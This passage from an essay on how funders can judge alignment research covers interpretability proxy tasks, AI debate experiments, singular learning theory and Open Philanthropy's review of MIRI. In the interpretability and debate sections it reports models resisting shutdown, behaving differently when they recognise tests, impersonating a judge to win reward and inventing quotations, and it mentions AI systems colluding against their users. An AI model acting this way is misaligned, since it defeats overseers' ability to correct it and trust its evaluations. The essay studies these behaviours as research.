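Another commenter defended thinking first. They listed concepts that came largely from philosophical or mathematical reasoning, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Galileo's idea of relative motion, information theory and Turing machines. Another was Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal", a regular structure without a repeating pattern. The commenter accepted that people remember the successes, but said that most experiments are forgotten too and that a few very valuable concepts could justify many failures.

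The list refutes the claim that good concepts come only from experiments. But it includes only successes, so it gives no failure rate and can't show that agent foundations is a good bet. The anonymous critic also replied that scientists kept ideas like these because they survived later experiments. That is true of Schrödinger's prediction, which biologists could check, so it is probably the best example on the list. However, the critic exaggerated in saying that the approach Altair described had "failed universally".

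Altair answered that "experiments" didn't mean all contact with reality. Altair constantly worries about whether assumptions match the world, and plans to work out concrete applications once there is a theory that makes strong claims. After a little over three years there isn't one, and Altair wouldn't be surprised to need a few more. This answer removes much of the disagreement, but the stronger tests can't be applied until such a theory exists. For now, a funder can only go by the schedule. In 2023 Altair hoped for a substantial body of work after six years, so it would be fair to ask in about 2029 what the theory predicts.

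At least one researcher in the thread had predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at predicting the kind of data Solomonoff induction is designed for, and said that they apparently do. The researcher called the link to agent foundations very loose. The result is the right type of evidence, but anyone who thinks language models are good at finding patterns in general would have expected it too, so it hardly supports the theory.

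### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

Running experiments doesn't guarantee relevance either. Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team found it easy to fool themselves about their progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how they now try to avoid this. They state a final goal, or "North Star", such as stopping models from acting differently when people test them. They then choose a proxy task on a current model, such as suppressing one known case of that behaviour. A proxy task is good enough if success would make them believe they had moved closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including reading the model's written reasoning, and invent new ones only when those fail.

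Before giving up on complete reverse-engineering, the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that try to break a network's internal activity into separate, understandable features. It measured progress mainly by how few features it needed to reproduce the original activity and how accurately they reproduced it. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much error would be acceptable, and the error showed no sign of going away. When researchers remove part of a network, the rest also compensates, which makes it hard to tell what the removed part did. And models increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and tool use, which are harder to analyze.

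The team learned more from a proxy task, which tested its prediction that a classifier built from understandable features would cope better with unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly false. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, although it still considers them useful for finding things nobody was looking for. It thinks complete reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several, judged by what it enables people to do. A theorist who measures progress by counting theorems is in much the same position as the team was in 2024, with a rising score that has no known connection to the goal.

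Simple methods sometimes make a grand explanation unnecessary. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looks like the behaviour in the theorems about power-seeking. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish its mathematics problems and allow the shutdown. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied. (Another group, Palisade, found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted.)

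The team's main example of its method comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed directions in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent its awareness of being tested. Nanda and colleagues write that the model then showed misalignment at a rate of roughly 8%.

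The original figures are less dramatic. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 "honeypot" prompts, each giving the model a chance to misbehave. More than 80% of the time, the unaltered model remarked that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved on none of the prompts. Anthropic then suppressed 14 directions in separate runs. The highest rate of misbehaviour was 8–9%, and most runs had a rate of zero or between 1% and 5%.

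The effect was probably real, because suppressing ten random directions produced no misbehaviour. It also varied by test, with misbehaviour rising to a few per cent at most on 50 prompts about sabotaging research and staying at zero on a test about financial crime. The older Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypot prompts and more than 40% of the sabotage prompts, so the new model really was better behaved. Anthropic couldn't rule out that some of the directions mixed awareness of tests with something about ethics.

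Nanda and colleagues also present the case as a success for simple methods, because the best direction came from comparing a pair of prompts. That is fair for the honeypot test, but in longer simulated conversations, one of the two directions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour came from a sparse autoencoder.

A common objection to the method is that a proxy can stop tracking its goal without anyone noticing. Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers must choose between understanding the machine and improving the metric, and warns that a tool for putting a model's thoughts into words can describe thoughts the model never had. The DeepMind team gives its own example, a lie detector that catches a model only if it has written "I should lie now". The detector would score very well on a benchmark but miss real deception.

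Anthropic's honeypot score was a proxy that had partly stopped working. Researchers could easily see this because the model kept mentioning the test. A model that recognised tests without saying so could also have scored zero, and researchers would have had no warning. This may already have happened in individual cases. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model refused to delete incriminating files and said nothing about being in a test, but it deleted them when researchers suppressed a direction associated with testing. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 talks about being tested significantly more often than earlier models do, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

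The DeepMind team's answer is to keep trying to break its own proxies and to replace them when they no longer track the goal. That will catch some failures, but the team, like a theorist, can't compare its proxies with the systems it is worried about. Theory could help by explaining when models behave differently under test, so that researchers could expect a proxy to fail before they relied on it.

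### From proofs about debate to experiments

AI safety via debate, the method Bob worked on in Wentworth's story, started as theory and has since faced several of these tests. Two copies of a strong AI system debate before a weaker judge, which can be a person or another AI system. Researchers hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei developed the idea when language models were too weak to test it, so they relied on conceptual arguments and a toy experiment, according to Quanta Magazine.

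Complexity theory, which studies how much computing different problems require, makes this hope precise. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, far too long for the judge to repeat. The judge can ask both for the state of the calculation halfway through. If they disagree, the first error is in the first half, and if they agree, it must be in the second. The judge repeats the question for that half, and after 20 rounds only one step is left to check.

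Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that this kind of saving is very general. If a circuit with *s* logic gates can compute the answer to a question, there is a debate in which the judge needs to read at most log *s* + 3 bits. For a circuit with about a billion gates, that is 33 bits.

The proofs depend on strong assumptions about the players. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgement as an oracle, a function that returns a fixed yes or no for every question. Real judges have biases that a debater can learn to exploit. A dishonest debater might also split a false claim into so many parts that an honest opponent couldn't find the faulty one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to prevent this by having one side break up the claim while the other estimates how likely each part is to be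 true. But its guarantees hold only if the debaters find nearly the best replies and the training signal faithfully reflects the rules of the game. Researchers who trained language models to play this version reported in 2026 that both assumptions systematically failed.

The theory can still be roughly right when its assumptions are only roughly true. It suggests that judges should do better after a debate than after hearing a single AI advocate (a setup researchers call "consultancy"), and that stronger debaters should make judges more accurate. Someone who thinks skilled arguers mostly mislead people would predict the opposite, so these predictions test the theory.

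Early results were mixed. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher reported that debate was the only method tested in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy. But debate worked best when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, and part of the benefit may have come from their quoting it. When judges could see everything, they often did no better with debate than alone.

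In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this harder case with programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, a second model (the critic) agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers, and made no difference for the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked what the critic said.

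A single critique gave most of the benefit, and letting the models rebut each other added nothing measurable. This success is therefore only weak evidence for debate theory over the ordinary view that a second opinion helps. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge* objected that the set-up sounded like a grader with extra support rather than adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it wasn't adversarial.

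*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer test, run at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. The model soon learned to fool the judge. Partway through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic and was rewarded in that role for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong.

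Debate kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model using the correct answers. Debate raised the peak only slightly, but without it, accuracy then fell as training continued, and people who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop training. Two simpler remedies, showing the judge a pair of solutions and making the model number its steps, did worse than the plain baseline.

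When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, it stayed more accurate if it saw a rebuttal as well as the critique. This result fits debate theory more specifically, because it suggests that the exchange itself helped. But the critic invented quotations, and the rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. The idealised theory did not predict that a word limit would matter so much. Kenton and colleagues think training by debate will probably produce a critic that fools the judge unless somebody adds such limits.

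Carro, Mester and colleagues tested AI judges and 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Each person chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life, then saw an AI debate about it and chose again. By design, about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic.

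| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| People, single AI advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People, debate followed by a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |

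People's improvement supports the theory, since a single advocate produced none. But 57.6% is a low score, because guessing would be right half the time. The percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the second figure is about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carries over to related questions, but a p-value of 1.0 does not support that.

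AI judges had mixed results, which matters because developers would probably use them for most training. In an earlier experiment, however, they did better than people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that AI judges imitating particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time after debates about COVID-19, compared with 70.1% for people. Whether an AI judge can stand in for a person seems to depend heavily on the model and the subject.

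Debate has therefore passed some tests, though the effects are usually modest and depend on the set-up. Kenton and colleagues think the most important open question is whether debate works where nobody has an answer key, as with value judgements or open-ended research. They overcame misbehaviour caused by instructions in a prompt, but didn't try models that had learned to deceive during training. Nobody has tested debate with people judging systems far more capable than themselves, which is the case it was designed for.

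### Singular learning theory on real networks

Singular learning theory began further from AI safety. Sumio Watanabe developed it using algebraic geometry, including the theorem that Resolution's AI agents later translated into Lean. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that most classical results in statistics assume a regular model, where only one setting of the parameters gives the best fit. Neural networks aren't regular, so those results don't apply.

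The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. As ε shrinks, the volume of the set of parameter settings whose error is within ε of the best possible shrinks roughly like ε^λ. For a regular model with *d* parameters, λ = *d*/2. In a model with two parameters, *u* and *v*, whose excess error is (*u* + *v*)², raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount doesn't change the error. The good settings therefore form a strip instead of a small disc, and λ is 1/2 instead of 1. If ε becomes 100 times smaller, the strip's area becomes only 10 times smaller.

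The theory predicts which solution a learner will prefer. A Bayesian learner with *n* examples favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

*nL* + λ log *n*

where *L* is the solution's average error per example. A low λ works like a discount for simplicity, which *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection.

Suppose a network could settle on solution A, with *L* = 0.10 and λ = 10, or solution B, with *L* = 0.09 and λ = 50. It should settle on A until it has seen about 43,000 examples, and then switch to B. A classical criterion that penalizes the number of parameters would rank the more accurate B higher throughout, since both solutions belong to the same network and get the same penalty. The prediction that learning should go through stages, with simpler solutions first, is therefore distinctive and, at least on paper, of the strongest kind.

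Applying it to real networks is harder. The theorem is about Bayesian learning with a lot of data, whereas developers train networks by adjusting one set of parameters step by step. The coefficient is also difficult to calculate. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) is still limited to upper limits for very small networks. For larger ones, researchers estimate a local version by making random changes to the trained parameters, favouring changes that keep the error low, and averaging how much the error rises. *From Global to Local* (2025) benchmarks the sampling methods this requires.

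In small language models, the estimates have distinguished stages of learning and parts of the network with different functions. Researchers later made similar measurements on models with billions of parameters, but they didn't independently know what the parts did, so they couldn't tell whether the estimates reflected anything real.

In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun supplied such an account in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how Pythia-1B, an open language model with 154 saved training checkpoints, chooses the right closing bracket. They first identified the parts that do this by intervening on them, without looking at the geometry. Then they measured the geometry around all 144 parts at every checkpoint. If the theory is right, a part should become more tightly constrained as the model comes to depend on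 it more.

That is partly what they found. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in the geometry and in a part's importance had a median correlation of 0.51, and the result held on fresh inputs. But much of this came from a trend across the whole model, so the correlation is weaker evidence about individual parts than it first appears. The geometric measure was also the Fisher trace, an average of how steeply the error rises around the trained parameters. Researchers had long used Fisher information to judge the importance of parameters, so the main result is a success for this simple baseline.

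A measure closer to the learning coefficient, which counts the constrained directions, did track changes in importance across the model's parts in general, but not the continued growth of a bracket-matching part that had already formed. Ji and colleagues also found that, at this scale, the usual estimator with standard settings moved each parameter by several times its own size. This changed the model's predictions, so the estimator was no longer measuring the area around the trained network. Tighter settings kept the predictions intact, but the estimate then reflected only the researchers' starting assumptions. These problems put earlier measurements on large models in some doubt.

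Experiments on real language models can now produce evidence against singular learning theory, which is mostly not yet true of agent foundations. But no one has tested the use that matters for safety, which is warning developers that a dangerous ability or goal is forming. In a fair test, researchers would record a forecast during training based on the learning coefficient, the theory's geometric measure, before anyone tested the model's behaviour. They would then compare it with forecasts from the ordinary error curve and from Fisher information. If the learning coefficient added no predictive information to those, the theory would have failed as a warning system, even if all its theorems were true.

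## What expert reviewers can establish: the 2016 review of MIRI

Experiments of that kind can't yet test most formal alignment theories, so funders usually ask experts to read and judge the work. Open Philanthropy did this with MIRI's research in 2016 and published much of what the reviewers wrote, which few funders have done for formal alignment research. The experts mostly agreed that the work would do little to reduce AI risk, but they disagreed surprisingly often about how new or difficult the mathematics was.

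### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. MIRI sent five, all from its work on highly reliable agent design.

| Result | Subject | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Software that checks proofs about software like itself | Two advisers, one outside academic |
| "Optimal Predictors" (unfinished draft) | Estimating the results of calculations too long to carry out | Two advisers, two outside academics |
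| "Inductive Coherence" | Credences that respect logical relations | Two advisers, two outside academics |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Learning from patterns when answers arrive later and later | Two advisers, two outside academics |
| Logical induction (unpublished) | Credences that respect both logic and patterns | Daniel Dewey and Paul Christiano |

The four advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The outside academics were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda related to safety. The advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff then discussed everything in a day-long meeting.

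Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute and to avoid older papers that Christiano might have worked on. These were good reasons, but as a result the reviewers may not have seen MIRI's most impressive work.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine of the reviews and the questions behind them. Outside academics answered questions about novelty, technical quality and clarity. They also estimated how long somebody else would need to get similar results, on a scale running from a graduate student with a month to a handful of specialists with six months. When they judged a paper's significance, the question was what it added to the understanding of reasoning with limited time for deduction. Open Philanthropy left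 AI risk to its advisers and asked them:

- Is the obstacle that MIRI hopes to overcome real and important?
- If it is, how far do these results address it?
- Does the approach suit the obstacle better than others would, and is anyone else better placed to overcome it?
- What are the likeliest ways for the work to prove relevant to the safety of future machine-learning systems, and the likeliest ways for it to prove irrelevant?
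- How promising is it compared with other safety research, considering both the chance that it is relevant and its importance if it is?

These questions cover most of the path from a theorem to a reduced risk, but none asks whether developers would use the result.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research it might fund. It called the judgement about potential especially tentative. Reviewers generally found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, although "Optimal Predictors" got very mixed reviews and the theorem-proving paper impressed them. Summarizing its advisers' view, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The comparison was harsh because seven people had written the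 four papers, though they had also done other work in that time.

The advisers generally didn't think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if people developed transformative AI through deep learning within 20 years.

### A good paper on a doubtful problem

The theorem-proving paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, starts from software that updates itself. Before a program installs a new version, it might require a proof that the new version is safe. The new version will check its own successors with the same kind of proof, so the old program needs some reason to trust proofs in its own logic. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, which rules out the simplest justification, a proof that the logic is consistent.

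In Fallenstein and Kumar's method, a program with *n* levels of trust can approve a successor with *n* − 1 levels, which can approve one with *n* − 2, and so on until no levels are left. Each level requires the further assumption that a certain kind of enormous infinite set exists. They implemented the method in HOL, a logic that computers use to check proofs.

The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. As far as the reviewer knew, nobody had previously built this kind of tower to any chosen height in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't tried it on an actual self-updating program, and apparently hadn't built a proof checker such a program would need.

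Both advisers doubted that the obstacle was real, since they expected practical AI systems to rely more on rules of thumb and evidence than on proofs. One called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. This adviser thought that AI based on theorem proving was improbable and would take longer to arrive, if it came at all, and that there would probably be easier ways around the problem. The other adviser rated the paper as fairly typical of safety research, thinking its assumptions somewhat less plausible than those behind other proposals but the case for its relevance stronger if they held.

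Neither adviser felt well qualified to judge the technical side, but their doubts concerned how future AI would reason, so they didn't need to be. The outside reviewer's praise was no evidence that future AI would prove theorems about itself. Open Philanthropy got a useful answer by asking different people whether the mathematics was good and whether future AI would reason that way. An overall score from each person might have hidden that the mathematics was good but the problem doubtful.

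In his comments on the reviews, Soares said that nobody at MIRI planned to build AI systems out of theorem provers, and that the aim was to encourage people who verify software to develop tools for programs that change themselves. The paper could therefore be useful in a way the advisers hadn't really assessed. Progress was also slow. Kumar's follow-up project had run into so many practical problems that HOL itself needed more development.

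### Disagreements about the mathematics

The two outside reviewers of the paper on delays gave very different accounts of it, even though experts might be expected to agree about theorems, if not about AI risk.

The paper concerns a forecaster that predicts the results of longer and longer calculations, so it finds out about its mistakes later and later. In one difficult case, the questions come in ever-larger batches. A single coin toss settles every answer in a batch, and the forecaster sees none of them until the batch is over. It can't do better than chance, although in hindsight there will always be a simple rule that did well. Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor therefore aimed for a weaker guarantee. If one of the available rules always makes the best possible use of the evidence so far, their method eventually predicts as well as that rule.

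| | One outside reviewer | The other outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to get similar results | A couple of weeks for an expert, and a month or two to write a correct proof | A day or two for a competent graduate student |
| Earlier work | Many related papers, at least two of which allow unbounded delays | No other paper on unbounded delays |
| The proof | Has several specific gaps, probably fixable with considerable effort | Needs to be tighter |
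| Value | Only vaguely relevant to reasoning with limited deduction | Adds very little to what people already know |

The reviewer who found the gaps also wondered why the paper didn't use the simplest standard method, which gives more weight to rules with better records. Soares replied that the paper included the batch case to show that this method fails. He conceded that the proof had been "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications.

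Each reviewer had evidently missed something, but both agreed that the result had little value, and so did the adviser who reviewed it. A funder could reasonably trust that shared conclusion more than either reviewer's estimate of difficulty. Unlike some of Eriksson's readers, none of the reviewers seems to have been impressed by notation alone.

The adviser's list of more promising approaches included papers by Christiano and Steinhardt, two of the four advisers, and the adviser admitted that it was a very biased sample. People who know enough to compare safety approaches usually have an approach of their own, which is hard to avoid in a small field. Christiano, however, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI. He had also been thinking about these topics the longest, and Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand them better. His optimism and longer experience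 may also go together because people who find a subject unpromising soon stop thinking about it.

The adviser who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" gave an example of research they would rather see. Q-learning, a popular way of training systems by reward, systematically overestimates how good situations are. In a system that reasons, this could become overconfidence. Other researchers had found a correction, double Q-learning, and shown that it improved performance. Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile, but thought the machine-learning community would do it without MIRI. So part of the disagreement was about what others would do anyway, which the reviewer's opinion of the paper couldn't settle.

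Another problem was that Open Philanthropy had "Inductive Coherence" and the paper on delays reviewed separately, although Soares regarded them as a single result. He found neither very interesting alone and cared mainly about the conflict between their methods. A reviewer who correctly called one of the papers unexciting might therefore never have considered what MIRI thought was important. The adviser on "Inductive Coherence" did notice the conflict and said it might be the more interesting part.

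### MIRI's forecast

Before the reviews, Nick Beckstead, who led the grant investigation, asked Soares to predict them. For each paper, Soares gave probabilities that the outside reviewers would think it bad, "meh" or good.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | 25% | 65% | 10% | The reviewer was impressed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither reviewer was impressed |
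| Delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both were unfavourable |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, counting the advisers |

Soares was right to expect little enthusiasm. He was too pessimistic about the theorem-proving paper, which he gave only a 15% chance of seeming good to the advisers as a contribution to reducing AI risk. He was also too optimistic about the proof in the paper on delays, having said he would be quite surprised if anyone thought that result was incorrect.

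According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI had also warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Yudkowsky gave a reason in the email where he predicted that usable techniques would have simple cores. He expected any reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for five years to think, on seeing the solution, that they could have found it themselves. His example was Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect, where the central idea is simple although the theorems about it are complicated.

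If Yudkowsky is right that a great idea can look easy once somebody has explained it, the difficulty of reproducing a result is a poor guide to its usefulness. But trivial ideas look easy too, so his argument gives no reason to think that MIRI's easy results were great. It also weakens the case for the theorem-proving paper, which reviewers admired partly because it was hard.

### Could a bad review have counted against MIRI?

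A poor reception could lower a funder's estimate of the chance that MIRI had made real progress, but not by much. Suppose the funder started at 50% and accepted Soares's figures for how likely each reception was if the progress was real. The paper on delays would then have had a 92% chance of a lukewarm or bad reception even if the progress was real. If worthless work always got such a reception, seeing one would lower the funder's estimate only to 48%. If all four papers failed to impress, and their receptions were independent, the estimate would fall to about 33%. The receptions weren't independent, since reviewers could dislike all four papers for the same reason, so the true fall would be smaller.

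A good reception would have mattered much more. If worthless work had a 2% chance of impressing the reviewers, praise for the paper on delays would have raised the funder's credence from 50% to 80%.

This imbalance is not dishonest, because any rare success is strong evidence and its absence is weak evidence. But MIRI itself predicted how rare success would be, and a group whose work had no value would have good reason to make the same prediction. A funder who accepts such a prediction needs some other result that would count heavily against the programme.

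Soares said he would be very surprised if an adviser claimed to understand precisely why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, understood the result in "Inductive Coherence", and still thought that it didn't bear on the question. No adviser whose review was published fits that description. The adviser who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" thought it very possible that they had misjudged the result, and the adviser who reviewed the paper about delays wasn't sure which obstacle MIRI had in mind.

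Dewey came closest, because he had spent a long time on the agenda and ended up with a low credence in it. In a public exchange after the grant, a critic of MIRI said it was hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before. The critic argued that if MIRI couldn't convince Dewey, it had little prospect of working with the rest of the AI community.

Soares replied that a summary Dewey wrote partway through the review had revealed many misunderstandings, which Soares blamed largely on himself. He also said he had meant to warn Open Philanthropy that the papers themselves were weak evidence about MIRI's output, but he thought its staff had taken the warning to apply only to the outside reviews. MIRI was therefore surprised that Open Philanthropy gave the advisers' reviews so much weight in its decision, and Soares said the staff were surprised at that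 reaction.

The critic seems right about the work's prospects, whether or not the theory is correct. A theorist will rarely get a better audience than a sympathetic reader with 100 hours to spare, and a busy engineer will spend far less time on the theory. The difficulty of explaining the work was therefore evidence that developers wouldn't use it, even if it was poor evidence that the work was wrong.

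### From $500,000 to $3.75 million

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy instead gave $500,000 for one year, when MIRI's annual budget was about $2 million. It said one could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

Much of Open Philanthropy's case for the $500,000 grant had little to do with the five results. MIRI had been early to describe the alignment problem, and it brought people into the field. Its senior staff had also given a lot of time to the review. Open Philanthropy also thought that its own assessment might be wrong, and that if the work was better than it looked, MIRI would find it harder than most groups to raise money elsewhere.

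Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year and to reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two. By then it would probably want a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the relevance of the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

The larger grant came sooner, in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half its budget. The main new evidence was one very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy didn't name the reviewer, but described them as a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in the field. It had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one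 would look like a special endorsement.

On balance, its advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, but it had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable.

One enthusiastic expert is weak evidence if a funder keeps asking until it finds one. If each qualified person had a 10% chance of loving a piece of work, a funder who asked ten people would have a 65% chance of finding at least one enthusiast. Open Philanthropy didn't say how many people it had asked about logical induction. In its favour, the new review concerned a better result than most of the 2016 reviewers had seen, and the funder took the reviewer's reputation into account. But Open Philanthropy said the review helped with its earlier difficulty in judging technical quality. Its advisers had mainly doubted the work's relevance, which even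 a brilliant proof might not establish.

### What became of the work

MIRI published the result as *Logical Induction* (2016), which *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant, more modestly describes it as an early attempt. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory also proves that these reasoners can make well-calibrated predictions about other programs, including one another. But the theory sets no upper limit on what such a reasoner could do.

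*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to a problem with FairBot, a program that reads another program's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate too. When its search is limited, FairBot either finds a proof or doesn't. Logical induction would let it assign a probability to a claim it hasn't proved. The introduction also warns that AI systems able to read one another's code might collude against the people they work for.

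*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) continues another line of MIRI's work from the period, on the "grain of truth" problem. The problem is to find a set of strategies broad enough that when players learn about one another's behaviour and respond as well as they can, none of them uses a strategy that the others had ruled out. Soares thought reviewers would have been more impressed by MIRI's paper on this problem, and gave it at least a 40% chance of a good reception. MIRI offered the paper for review, but Open Philanthropy didn't review it because it failed to meet other criteria.

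All this is evidence that the mathematics was fruitful, but the people using it are still mostly theorists. Nobody seems to have used logical induction to change how a deployed AI system works or how developers test one.

Some researchers at MIRI continued to work on agent foundations after the institute moved its main effort elsewhere in 2017. The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about its work producing significant results in time. Managers had considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as an independent group with separate funding. In August, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and hadn't yet found funding.

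The advisers' consensus about deep learning has held up best. They agreed that MIRI's work would be especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI by 2036, though they didn't predict that it would. That outcome now looks much more likely than it did in 2016, and after ten years no use of MIRI's work for that kind of AI has appeared.

MIRI was right that the two papers on logical uncertainty were worth more together than apart. Combining their advantages led to logical induction within months, so anyone who judged the programme only by those papers underestimated what its researchers could do next. Soares hoped that basic research might move the field towards AI whose reasoning people understand, but that has not happened so far.

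Open Philanthropy's 2017 bet is harder to judge. Research with a 10% chance of being extremely valuable would turn out not to be nine times out of ten, so the lack of such value is only mild evidence that the estimate was too high. The closure of the team doesn't fully vindicate the sceptics either. They mostly doubted that the work was relevant, while MIRI's leaders decided there wasn't enough time to finish it. Both are reasons not to fund more of it, but slower AI development would resolve only the doubt about time.

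### Surveys of expert priorities

Open Philanthropy relied on about a dozen people who had read the work closely. Surveys include more people, but their questions are about whole areas of research and are usually a sentence or two long.

For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Only 53 did, mostly rating areas they knew. To rank the 76 areas with enough answers, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability, both rated from 1 to 5.

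| Area | Rank of 76 | Importance | Tractability | Product | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 8 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 10 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 11 |
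| Embedded agency | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 68 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 8.89 | 3 |

Embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, is the closest match to MIRI's old agenda. It ranked low, but its raters' average answer was between neutral and agreeing that solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. "Severe" meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, so the question wasn't specifically about human extinction. "Tractable" meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this definition puts slow research at a disadvantage.

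The exact ranks mean little. If individual ratings of decision theory had a standard deviation of about one point, a rough 95% confidence interval for its product would run from 8.8 to 14.9, which would put it anywhere from the top 32 areas to around 69th. The survey is better evidence that these experts preferred practical evaluation and monitoring to theory in general, because that pattern holds across many areas.

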